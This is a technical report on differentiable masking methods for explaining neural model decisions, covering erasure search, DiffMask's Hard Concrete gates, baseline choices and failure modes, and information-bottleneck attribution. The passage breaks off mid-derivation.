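# Differentiable Masking of Inputs and Hidden States to Attribute Model Decisions

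## What it means to explain a decision by removing parts of the input

Differentiable masking is a family of methods for explaining individual decisions of a trained neural network. These methods look for words or internal vectors that can be replaced with an uninformative stand-in without changing the network's output, and the ones that must stay form the explanation. The search uses gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of numbers that also trains networks, so it does not have to try combinations one by one. Researchers did most of the founding experiments between 2019 and 2021, on models far smaller than those of 2026.

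### From tokens to probabilities

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. Each layer of the network then computes a new vector for every token position from the vectors in the layer below. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer also mixes in vectors from other positions through a weighted average, whose weights are called attention. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. BERT-base, which several early masking experiments studied, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each, so a 25-token sentence produces 300 hidden states. Finally, the model turns one or more of the top layer's hidden states into a score for each possible answer and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

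Attribution scores each part of an input, or of the network's internal state, by how much a given output depends on it. If a sentiment classifier outputs "positive" for "a dull plot but superb acting", an attribution might put nearly all the weight on "superb". That looks right to a reader, but looking right is weak evidence that the attribution is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They worry about a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation.

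Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation. So neither human approval nor human performance can test faithfulness. They add that strict faithfulness is probably impossible for any method, since an explanation is an approximation and loses something, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree instead.

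The distinction matters more now that models write their own explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more exactly, by two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone intervenes on the input, and the model's training must have covered interventions of that kind. The second condition matters a great deal for methods that delete words. There is still no agreed test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have to rely on proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models.

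### Erasure and its cost

Erasure gives attribution a definite meaning by removing tokens, running the network again and checking whether the output changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied this to word-vector dimensions, hidden units and whole words. For whole words, it posed the problem of finding the fewest whose removal changes the model's label. Work on masks mostly reverses this problem, as in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020), which describes erasure search as looking for the largest set of parts that can be removed entirely without changing the prediction.

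Write $x$ for an input of $n$ tokens, $f$ for the network, $S$ for the set of positions to keep, and $x_S$ for the input with something uninformative at every other position. The problem is then

$$\min_{S}\ |S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(x)\,\|\,f(x_S)\big] \le m,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of tokens kept, $D$ measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are, and $m$ is the largest difference one will tolerate. Any $S$ that meets the condition is a sufficient subset.

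Removing part of the input means replacing it with an uninformative vector, often called a baseline, which must be chosen carefully. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of sufficiency, depending on whether the output stays the same for one fixed replacement, with high probability for replacements sampled from some distribution, or for every possible replacement within some range. A subset can be sufficient with one replacement but not with another, so a claim that some tokens suffice is incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

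Another difficulty is that $n$ tokens have $2^n$ subsets, since each token is either in or out. A 25-token sentence has 33,554,432 subsets, and testing them all would take more than nine hours at a thousand network runs per second. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) wanted exact answers to compare with their own method, so they used a small one-layer sentiment model and kept only sentences of at most 25 words, which made up 54% of their data.

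Cleverer search does not remove the difficulty in general. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (the simplest common kind of artificial neuron), even with one fixed stand-in. No known method solves NP-complete problems quickly in the worst case. It is also NP-hard to guarantee a subset within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon$ above zero. When $\epsilon$ is small, that guarantee is barely better than keeping all $n$ tokens, which is never off by more than a factor of $n$. These results concern the worst case, so heuristics may still do well on ordinary sentences, and every practical method is a heuristic.

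### Removing one token at a time

The cheapest heuristic is leave-one-out. It scores token $i$ by the drop in the model's confidence when only that token goes missing:

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $y$ is the original prediction and $x_{-i}$ is the input without token $i$. This takes $n$ extra runs instead of $2^n$.

Removing one token at a time (leave-one-out) fails when two tokens carry the same evidence. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "brilliant", and a classifier outputs $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$, where $i_1$ and $i_2$ are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is missing. The output is 1 with both words and stays 1 if either one is removed, so both words score zero, even though they alone determine the output and removing both lowers it to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje,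 2017) demonstrates this with a small network of the same form and calls the effect saturation.

One fix is to remove one token at a time and recompute all the scores after each removal. Once "superb" is gone, the decision depends on "brilliant", so "brilliant" stays. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, build a search on this idea. They remove features one by one, always choosing the one whose removal least reduces the model's support for its decision, and then add back the last few removed until the model makes the same decision again. For 25 tokens, the removal stage takes 325 runs of the network. The choice of which of two equivalent words to keep is arbitrary, so they set the first sufficient subset aside and search the remaining features again, repeating this until what is left no longer supports the decision. In one beer review they found three separate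 groups of words, each enough alone for the model to predict a good aroma.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a similar procedure, which they named input reduction, to see which words would remain. They repeatedly deleted the least important word as long as the prediction did not change, and widened the search slightly to find the shortest remaining input. The best-known example comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages. The model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction then cut the question to the single word "did" and left the passage untouched. The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

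This was typical, with questions shrinking to 2.3 words on average. Crowd workers who answered the original questions scored 80.6 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, while a separate group scored 31.7 on the reduced questions. When workers had to choose between a reduced question and one with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, a model with a different architecture also made the same prediction from the reduced inputs 81.3% of the time.

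Feng and colleagues attribute the problem more to the models than to the method. Ordinary training doesn't lower a network's confidence on fragments, so it remains high. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", although the passage also mentions where the other team practiced and nobody could answer without the name. The low score for "Broncos" was accurate because the model gave the same answer without it. When they trained the models further to be uncertain on reduced inputs, accuracy on normal questions held steady and the average reduced input grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. One question that had been reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?".

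I read that last result as showing that the words that remain after erasure depend heavily on how a model handles inputs unlike any it trained on, which is why the condition about training coverage matters. "Did" correctly solves the erasure problem for that model, but it is not the model's reason for its answer to the full question.

### Why gradients and attention give no guarantee

Given these troubles, gradients and attention weights would be convenient alternatives, because they can be read directly off the network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes under a tiny change to a token's vector. In the "superb" and "brilliant" example it is zero for both words, for the same reason that leave-one-out fails. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, note that a linear image classifier has the same gradient for every image,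 so the gradient cannot show which parts of a particular image mattered. The meaning of attention weights is disputed. Jain and Wallace found quite different attention weights that left a model's predictions almost unchanged, and concluded that the weights do not explain the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the search had treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. Whichever side is right, neither gradients nor attention weights come from a run in which the low-scored tokens were absent, so a token with a score near zero may still have shaped the output. Erasure rules this out for the run it tests, because nothing from a replaced token can reach the output, and people accept its drawbacks for that guarantee.

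### Counting 8s and 1s

De Cao and colleagues built a task simple enough for us to see what erasure returns. The model receives a query of two digits and a sequence of up to ten digits, and outputs whether the first query digit occurs more often than the second. The model answers correctly on more than 99% of unseen sequences. Suppose the query is "8 and 1" and the sequence is 8 3 1 8 5 8 1. The sequence has three 8s and two 1s, so the output is yes.

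Seven digits have only 128 subsets. Assume that the model counts perfectly and that a removed digit counts as neither an 8 nor a 1. Some of the subsets then come out as follows:

| Digits kept | 8s | 1s | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all seven | 3 | 2 | yes |
| all except one 8 | 2 | 2 | no |
| all except one 1 | 3 | 1 | yes |
| two 8s and one 1 | 2 | 1 | yes |
| one 8 and one 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
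| one 8 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| none | 0 | 0 | no |

Half of the 128 subsets are sufficient, and the smallest are the three that contain only a single 8. Adding a 1 to one of these makes it insufficient, and adding another 8 makes it sufficient again. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, show that in general a sufficient explanation of a single prediction can stop being sufficient when more of the input is added, which is partly why such explanations are hard to compute. Leave-one-out instead credits all three 8s, because removing any one of them produces a tie, and gives the 1s no credit.

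De Cao and colleagues report that exact erasure search on this task always ended with one digit. This result is correct in that the model does output yes when it receives one 8 and nothing else. But it may not describe what the model did with all seven digits, a concern called hindsight bias.

### Where learned masks came from

Learning which words to keep, instead of searching for them, first took hold in models that produce their own explanations. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained two networks together. A generator picks words from the text, and an encoder makes the prediction from those words alone. The training loss adds up the prediction error, the number of words picked and the number of breaks between picked and unpicked stretches, so the selection, which they call a rationale, should be "short and sufficient" and form coherent phrases.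 On beer reviews, 96% of the words picked for a beer's appearance fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance, against 81% for an attention-based comparison model, which is a measure of plausibility. The design helps with faithfulness because the encoder never receives the other words, but the generator does receive the full text and its choice goes unexplained. The method also trains a new model to produce rationales, so it cannot explain a model that has already been trained.

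Fong and Vedaldi worked on exactly that case, with images. They took a finished classifier, froze its parameters and attached to each pixel $u$ a number $m(u)$ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and lower values blur it or blend it into a flat color or noise. In what they call the preservation game, gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimize

$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 - f_c(\Phi(x_0; m)),$$

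where $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the image $x_0$ after masking, $f_c$ is the classifier's score for the class in question, $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of all the mask values, and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping pixels. A companion "deletion game" looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the score collapse. About 300 steps sufficed for an image. The optimizer also cheated: in one picture of a cup it drew fine swirls along the rim that threw the classifier off without hiding the cup. Fong and Vedaldi countered this with coarse, smooth masks and small random shifts of the image.

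De Cao and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2020, taking the frozen model from the image work and the hard choice between keeping and dropping a word from rationale extraction. A pixel mask can settle at 0.1 and still make a useful picture, but a token at 0.1 is still partly there, and a network may recover much of its information. Each token has a gate, a number that sets how much of the token gets through. The gate must be exactly zero to guarantee that the token played no part, but a gate that jumps between 0 and 1 has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

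## Building and training a gate that can switch a token off

De Cao and colleagues get the missing slope by making the gates random. During training they draw each gate from a distribution that returns exact zeros some of the time and shifts smoothly as its parameter changes, so gradient descent can adjust the parameter instead of the gate. They call the method DiffMask. Each training step begins with a run of the frozen model on the full input, which gives the original output $y$. DiffMask then draws a gate $z_i$ for each token and mixes the token's vector $x_i$ with a replacement vector $b$:

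$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b.$$

The model runs again on the mixed vectors and produces a new output $\hat{y}$. Gradient descent then adjusts the gate distributions to close more gates while keeping $\hat{y}$ near $y$.

Suppose a token's vector is $(2, -1)$ and $b$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$. A gate of 1 gives $(2, -1)$, a gate of 0 gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, and a gate of 0.1 gives $(0.65, 0.35)$, which still depends on the token. Replacing the vector instead of deleting the token keeps every later token in its original position. The same formula works for hidden states, except that each layer has its own $b$ and the second run can start from that layer.

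### What to put in a token's place

The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros, which needs no training and is easy to reproduce. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains how uncertain a language model is about its answer, still uses it on Llama and SmolLM3 models. De Cao and colleagues object that multiplying by zero assumes the zero vector carries no information, which nothing in ordinary training ensures.

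*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a failure of integrated gradients in a large language model. This method adds up gradients along a straight line from a starting vector to the real input. When the starting vector is all zeros, the points near it are unlike anything in the model's training data, and their large gradients dominate the total. In one example, the method gave far too much credit to early tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. Integrated gradients is a different method from gating, but a gate of 0.1 with $b = 0$ produces the same kind of shrunken vector.

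Some researchers use the average of all embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens). An average is closer in size to real token vectors, but it usually isn't the vector of any token. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) reject both zeros and averages because these can feed the model artificial signals. They replace the word with a special mask token, which they say removes the word's meaning without creating unusual inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA models.

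I think that argument is too strong for those models. They learned by predicting the next token, not by filling in masked ones, so their training never gave a mask token the meaning "nothing here". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* counts zero vectors, random tokens and arbitrary masks as out of distribution for a model that did not train with them. Its own model, Steerling-8B, belongs to a family that learns by restoring text with anywhere from none to all of its tokens masked, so mask tokens are familiar inputs for these models at any masking rate. BERT falls in between because it also trained on masked text, but with only about 15% of tokens selected for prediction, so a sentence with 90% of its tokens masked is still unlike its training data.

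Recent work on next-token models often uses an existing token as the baseline instead. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the responses of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B by putting the end-of-sequence token at every position under study. The models were trained on this token, but it marks the end of a text, so a row of them in the middle of a prompt is an odd input. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space as its baseline, even for hidden states. A space is fairly neutral as text, but its embedding may be very different from a hidden state in a middle layer. DiffMask avoids this mismatch by using a separate $b$ for each layer.

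Another option is to copy the vector from the same position in another input. The copied vector is realistic by itself, but its content can also affect the output. If "awful" replaces "superb", the output may change because "awful" is present, not because "superb" is missing. Averaging the model's outputs over many plausible replacements reduces this problem but takes many model runs per mask. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, list this averaging among existing remedies and note that the more elaborate replacements can introduce their own artifacts. Random noise is another possible replacement, and it can also serve as the gate itself, with relevance measured in bits.

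De Cao and colleagues learn $b$ along with the gates, so they don't have to assume that zeros are neutral. Training can find a vector that disturbs the model little when it replaces many different tokens. But because gradient descent optimizes $b$ to preserve the model's outputs, $b$ can end up supplying information instead of merely removing it. Sharing one $b$ across a dataset limits this, because the same vector has to preserve the outputs for both positive and negative reviews.

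*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and averages as possible replacements for RoBERTa, and warns that attributions are reliable only if the choice is appropriate. The mask token is the natural choice for a model trained on heavily masked text. For a next-token model, no replacement is clearly neutral, so it makes sense to train one mask with each of two replacements and put more trust in the tokens that both masks keep.

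### Closing gates without moving the output

DiffMask charges one unit for every gate that is not exactly zero. This is the L0 penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_0(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[z_i \neq 0].$$

A gate of 0.01 adds as much to the L0 penalty as a gate of 1, so the penalty falls only when a gate reaches zero. Fong and Vedaldi's pixel masks instead penalized the sum of the gate values, which falls when a gate shrinks from 1 to 0.1, even if it never closes.

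Write $\phi$ for the parameters that set the gates and $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset. The erasure problem then becomes

$$\min_{\phi,\, b} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \mathcal{L}_0(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}] \le m \ \text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{D}.$$

For $D$, De Cao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_k y_k \log (y_k / \hat{y}_k)$, where $k$ runs over the possible answers. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model originally put all its probability on one answer, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that answer's probability after masking. With a limit of 0.5, that probability can fall from 1 to 0.61. With a limit of 1, it can fall to 0.37, and a different answer may then become the most probable.

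Gradient descent cannot easily handle thousands of separate conditions. DiffMask therefore turns them into a price, a standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\phi,\, b}\ \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( \mathcal{L}_0(x) + \lambda \big( D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}] - m \big) \Big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many open gates a unit of divergence is worth. At $\lambda = 10$, closing a gate saves 1 and is worthwhile only if it raises the divergence by less than 0.1. Training adjusts $\lambda$ too, in the opposite direction from everything else. In its plainest form, the update after each batch of examples is

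$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{D} - m)\big),$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the batch's average divergence and $\eta$ is a learning rate, which sets the size of each step. With $\eta = 0.1$, $m = 0.5$ and $\bar{D} = 0.8$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.03. It keeps rising while the average stays above the limit, which makes closed gates more expensive until some reopen. Once the average drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls and more gates close.

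The relaxed problem is weaker than the original one. Since all $N$ examples share a single $\lambda$, the terms that contain it add up to

$$\lambda \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \big( D[y \,\|\, \hat{y}] - m \big) = \lambda N (\bar{D} - m),$$

where $\bar{D}$ is now the average over the dataset. Only this average matters. Two sentences with divergences of 0.1 and 0.9 meet a limit of 0.5 together, although one of them breaks it by a wide margin. Anyone who wants to use the mask for a particular sentence should therefore check the divergence for that sentence.

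Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, had already used a learned multiplier in a model that selects its own rationale. Lei and colleagues had used a fixed penalty per word, so the amount of selected text had to be tuned by trial and error. Bastings and colleagues instead set a target, such as 13% of the words, and minimized prediction error while the multiplier adjusted until the model met the target. By contrast, DiffMask limits the change in output and minimizes the number of open gates, which suits explaining the predictions of a model that is already trained.

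### Why the gates have to be random

Like an on-off gate, the L0 penalty has a gradient that gives no direction, because the penalty is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. Random gates solve this because averages over their outcomes change smoothly with the gate probabilities. If a gate is open with probability $\pi_i$, its expected penalty is $\pi_i$, so a small change in $\pi_i$ changes the expected penalty by the same amount.

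The expected divergence is harder. It averages over all $2^n$ possible masks, and in practice it has to come from a few samples. An old technique for this is REINFORCE, which draws a mask $z$, computes its total cost $C(z)$ and uses the identity

$$\nabla_\phi\, \mathbb{E}[C(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[ C(z)\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(z) \big].$$

In effect, REINFORCE makes masks with a low loss more likely and masks with a high loss less likely. It doesn't need the slope of the model's output with respect to a gate. But it scores all the gates in a sample with a single number, so if a mask over 25 tokens does well, it takes many samples to find out which of the 25 choices helped.

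Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, faced the same problem when they used gates to remove a network's weights. They rejected REINFORCE because its gradient estimates are so noisy. They also considered the straight-through estimator, which uses a hard switch but ignores the jump when computing gradients, which biases them. The concrete distribution gives accurate gradients and smooth random values between 0 and 1, but never exactly 0. Their solution, the Hard Concrete distribution, stretches the concrete distribution past 0 and sets negative values to 0.

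### The Hard Concrete gate step by step

Each gate has one trainable number, its location $\gamma$. A high $\gamma$ makes the gate likely to be open. The other settings stay fixed. DiffMask uses a temperature $\tau = 0.2$ and stretches the values to the range from $l = -0.2$ to $r = 1.0$. To draw a gate, start with a random number $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, and compute

$$s = \sigma\!\left( \frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \gamma}{\tau} \right), \qquad \bar{s} = s\,(r - l) + l, \qquad z = \min(1, \max(0, \bar{s})),$$

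where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

The term $\log u - \log(1-u)$ is noise centered on zero. Adding $\gamma$ shifts it up or down, and dividing by a small temperature pushes most values of $s$ close to 0 or 1. With DiffMask's settings, the stretch turns $s$ into $\bar{s} = 1.2s - 0.2$, which is negative whenever $s$ is below $1/6$. The last step sets these negative values to exactly zero.

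At $\gamma = 0$, a draw of $u = 0.3$ gives $s = 0.014$ and $\bar{s} = -0.18$, so the gate is 0. A draw of $u = 0.45$ gives $s = 0.27$ and a gate of 0.12. The gate is 0.86 at $u = 0.6$ and 0.999 at $u = 0.8$, but it never reaches 1 because $r$ is 1. Louizos and colleagues set the upper limit to 1.1 so that their gates could open fully. De Cao and colleagues kept it at 1 because they only need to tell zero from non-zero.

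The chance that a gate is not zero has an exact formula. The gate is zero when $s \le 1/6$, which means that the number inside $\sigma$ is at most $\log(1/5) = -1.609$. Multiplying by $\tau = 0.2$ and moving $\gamma$ to the other side gives

$$\log u - \log(1-u) \le -0.322 - \gamma.$$

The left side is at most $t$ exactly when $u \le \sigma(t)$, and since $u$ is spread evenly, this happens with probability $\sigma(t)$. The gate is therefore zero with probability $\sigma(-0.322 - \gamma)$ and non-zero with probability

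$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma(\gamma + 0.322).$$

For other settings the formula is $\sigma(\gamma - \tau \log(-l/r))$, which Louizos and colleagues also derive. The table below shows how the gate behaves at three locations.

| Location $\gamma$ | Exactly 0 | Between 0 and 0.9 | Above 0.9 | Chance of a non-zero gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
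| −3 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The expected L0 penalty is the sum, over all tokens, of the probability that a token's gate is non-zero. It can be computed without sampling and is differentiable at every $\gamma$. After training, each token's probability also serves as its attribution score.

The divergence still needs samples, but each sample now carries a useful gradient. Once $u$ is fixed, $z$ is an ordinary function of $\gamma$, and between the cut-offs its slope is

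$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \gamma} = \frac{(r-l)\, s\,(1-s)}{\tau}.$$

In the example with $u = 0.45$, this is 1.18. Gradient descent can multiply it by the slope of the divergence with respect to that gate, so each partly open gate is adjusted according to its own effect on the divergence, which REINFORCE cannot do. A gate that is exactly zero has no slope in that sample, so only the L0 penalty acts on it. Louizos and colleagues expected this to do little harm because the noise sometimes reopens the gate. At $\gamma = -3$, the gate is non-zero in about one draw out of 16.

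The DiffMask paper's appendix prints $l$ and $r$ in the wrong order in the stretching step, as $s(l - r) + r$. Under that formula a high $\gamma$ would close the gate, which contradicts the paper's description. Louizos and colleagues use the same order as this report, as does *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

### Exact zeros and open starts

Even a tiny gate value can let a whole token through, because many transformers rescale every vector to a standard size before using it. If $b$ is zero and a gate is 0.01, this rescaling can turn $0.01\,x_i$ back into nearly the same vector as $x_i$. The mask would then show the token as 99% removed even though the model received it almost intact. A learned $b$ makes the recovery less direct, but the mixed vector still differs from $b$ by a multiple of $x_i - b$, and later layers can use that difference. If the gate is exactly zero,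 the mixed vector is $b$ whatever the token was, so no information about the token can get through that position.

This guarantee applies only where the gate is placed. If the gate is on a hidden state in layer 6, other positions may already contain information about the token from layers 1 to 5. If the output stays the same when that gate closes, it can be produced without this hidden state, but it may still depend on the word.

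The gates start open. In DiffMask, a small network computes each $\gamma$, and De Cao and colleagues set its final bias to 5, so each gate initially has a 0.995 chance of being non-zero. In a 25-token sentence, an average of only about 0.12 tokens are missing at first. If $\gamma$ started at 0, more than 10 would be missing, chosen at random. The output would probably be far from the original before the network had learned anything about which tokens matter, and the multiplier would rise in response. Starting with open gates keeps the divergence near zero at first and lets the L0 penalty close them gradually. De Cao and colleagues call this initialization fundamental for good convergence.

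The trained gates are still random, so turning them into one fixed mask takes another rule. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use $\min(1, \max(0, \sigma(\gamma)(r-l) + l))$. With DiffMask's settings, this gives exactly 0 for every $\gamma$ below −1.61 and 0.99 at $\gamma = 5$, but 0.4 at $\gamma = 0$. The mask is therefore nearly binary only if training has pushed the locations $\gamma$ well away from the middle of this range.

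### How close the masks come to exact search

This kind of optimization could easily produce poor masks, so De Cao and colleagues compared it with exact erasure search on their one-layer sentiment model, a GRU (an older kind of network that reads words in order). They fitted a separate set of gates to each sentence, once using Hard Concrete and once using REINFORCE. For REINFORCE, they subtracted a running average of past losses, a common way to make its estimates less noisy.

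| Measure, in percent | Hard Concrete gates | REINFORCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision (kept tokens that exact search also kept) | 81.3 | 74.7 |
| Recall (exact search's tokens that the method also kept) | 85.9 | 80.8 |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 80.8 | 73.6 |
| Sentences with an optimal mask | 32.7 | 8.8 |
| Tokens kept | 30.6 | 33.1 |

The Hard Concrete gates found an optimal mask almost four times as often as the other method. Both methods kept similar shares of the tokens, so keeping more tokens does not explain the difference. The gates still missed the optimum in two thirds of the sentences, even with a tiny model and sentences of at most 25 words, and exact search cannot check the results on much longer sentences. A learned mask is therefore best treated as a good approximation, since a token it leaves out may still belong to one of the smallest sufficient subsets.

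The comparison also measures only how well the optimizer solves the erasure problem. An optimizer that matched exact search perfectly would have the same hindsight bias.

Bastings and colleagues found a similar advantage in models that pick their own rationales. They replaced the on-off choices of Lei and colleagues, which needed REINFORCE, with a gate stretched and clipped like the Hard Concrete gate but based on a different distribution. On beer reviews, with the same amount of text selected, the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked rose from 94.8% to 98.1% for appearance and from 80.5% to 89.8% for palate. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, but together with the GRU test it suggests that gates with usable gradients are easier to train.

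### Settings and signs of failure

For the two main experiments De Cao and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Sentiment, BERT-base | Question answering, BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL limit $m$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for the gates and $b$ | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate for $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Examples per batch | 64 | 8 |
| Passes over the data | 100 | 1 per layer for inputs, 4 for hidden states |

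The sentiment data has 8,544 training sentences, so 100 passes take about 13,400 steps. The question-answering data has 86,706 examples, so each pass takes roughly 10,800 steps. The multiplier's learning rate is more than 300 times that of the gates, so the weight on the divergence penalty can adjust before the masks have drifted far. The optimizer is a version of RMSprop, which divides each gradient by its recent average size. This probably helps at the start, because the slope of the L0 penalty is only 0.005 at $\gamma = 5$, compared with 0.24 at $\gamma = 0$.

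These numbers are starting points for BERT-sized models with a few possible answers or a short answer span. A model that generates long responses has a divergence at every output token, so a limit of 0.5 on the sum is much stricter than the same limit on the average.

If all gates stay open, the value of $\lambda$ helps to find the cause. The divergence is then close to zero, so $\lambda$ should fall and leave only the L0 penalty acting on the gates. If $\lambda$ is at zero and the gates still don't close, their parameters are hardly moving. The learning rate may be too low, or $\gamma$ may be so high that the penalty has almost no slope. At $\gamma = 15$, which DiffMask's small network can reach at its starting bias, the slope is about 0.0000002. If $\lambda$ is large, closing even a few gates must have pushed the divergence over its limit, which suggests that the limit is too tight or the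 replacement vector disrupts the model.

All gates closing is a more dangerous failure because it can look like success. De Cao and colleagues produced it on purpose by fitting the masks for hidden states to one sentence at a time, with $b$ learned for that sentence alone. Every gate closed at every layer. With all hidden states replaced, the output depended only on $b$, and gradient descent had found a $b$ that produced the right answer. The L0 penalty was at its minimum, but the mask explained nothing. When they still fitted one sentence at a time but did not learn $b$, the method found no meaningful patterns, so in their experiments it needed both a learned $b$ and training across many sentences.

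A fully closed mask can also be a correct solution to the erasure problem, because no token has to stay if the model gives the original answer when every token is replaced. Sridhar and colleagues show a brain-scan classifier that shifts toward "healthy" as more of the image is blacked out, even with the tumor still visible. With a model like this, the replacement alone could make masks nearly empty for healthy patients and much fuller for sick ones. Running the model once on a fully replaced input before training the gate shows which answer it defaults to.

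Leaks are the hardest failure to spot because the penalty and the divergence may both look reasonable. They show up as many gates with small non-zero values. Partly open gates are more common at higher temperatures. At $\gamma = 0$, a temperature of 0.2 puts 20% of the draws between 0 and 0.9, while a temperature of 1 puts 75% there. To check for leaks directly, one can set every gate below a threshold, such as 0.1, to exactly zero and run the model again. If the divergence jumps, the model was still using tokens that the mask showed as almost gone.

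## Using noise as the gate and measuring relevance in bits

DiffMask prevents leaks by closing gates completely. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) instead adds random noise to hide the small trace that leaks through. Later layers cannot subtract the noise, because it differs on every run, so a partly open gate lets through only a limited amount of information. Schulz and colleagues measure this amount in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They developed the method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA), for image classifiers, and other researchers soon applied it to text.

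### Replacing an activation with noise

Schulz and colleagues tested IBA on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Each layer of these networks slides small filters over the output of the layer below. This produces a grid of locations, with one number per filter at each location. Such a number is an activation, and all the activations from one filter form a channel. IBA picks one layer and replaces each activation $R$ in it with

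$$Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the gate, not the multiplier from DiffMask, and $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the same activation across many images. The activation passes unchanged at $\lambda = 1$ and is fully replaced by noise at $\lambda = 0$.

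Matching the noise to the layer keeps the values in the range that later layers usually receive. Noise with a much higher mean, for example, could act as strong evidence for some class. But the match is exact only when the gate is fully open or fully closed. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 for every image, $Z$ has a variance of $0.25\sigma^2 + 0.25\sigma^2$, half the normal variance. IBA also draws the noise separately for each activation, so a region of pure noise lacks the usual correlations between neighboring locations and between channels. Such regions therefore did not occur in training, even though each value in them is in the normal range.

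### From mutual information to a loss

The information bottleneck, an older idea from information theory, is a variable $Z$ that keeps what is useful for predicting a label $Y$ and as little else as possible. For IBA this means maximizing

$$I[Y; Z] - \beta\, I[R; Z],$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other, and $\beta$ sets the price of information. For the label, Schulz and colleagues use the classifier's ordinary training loss, the cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the target class.

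The price term is harder to compute. By definition,

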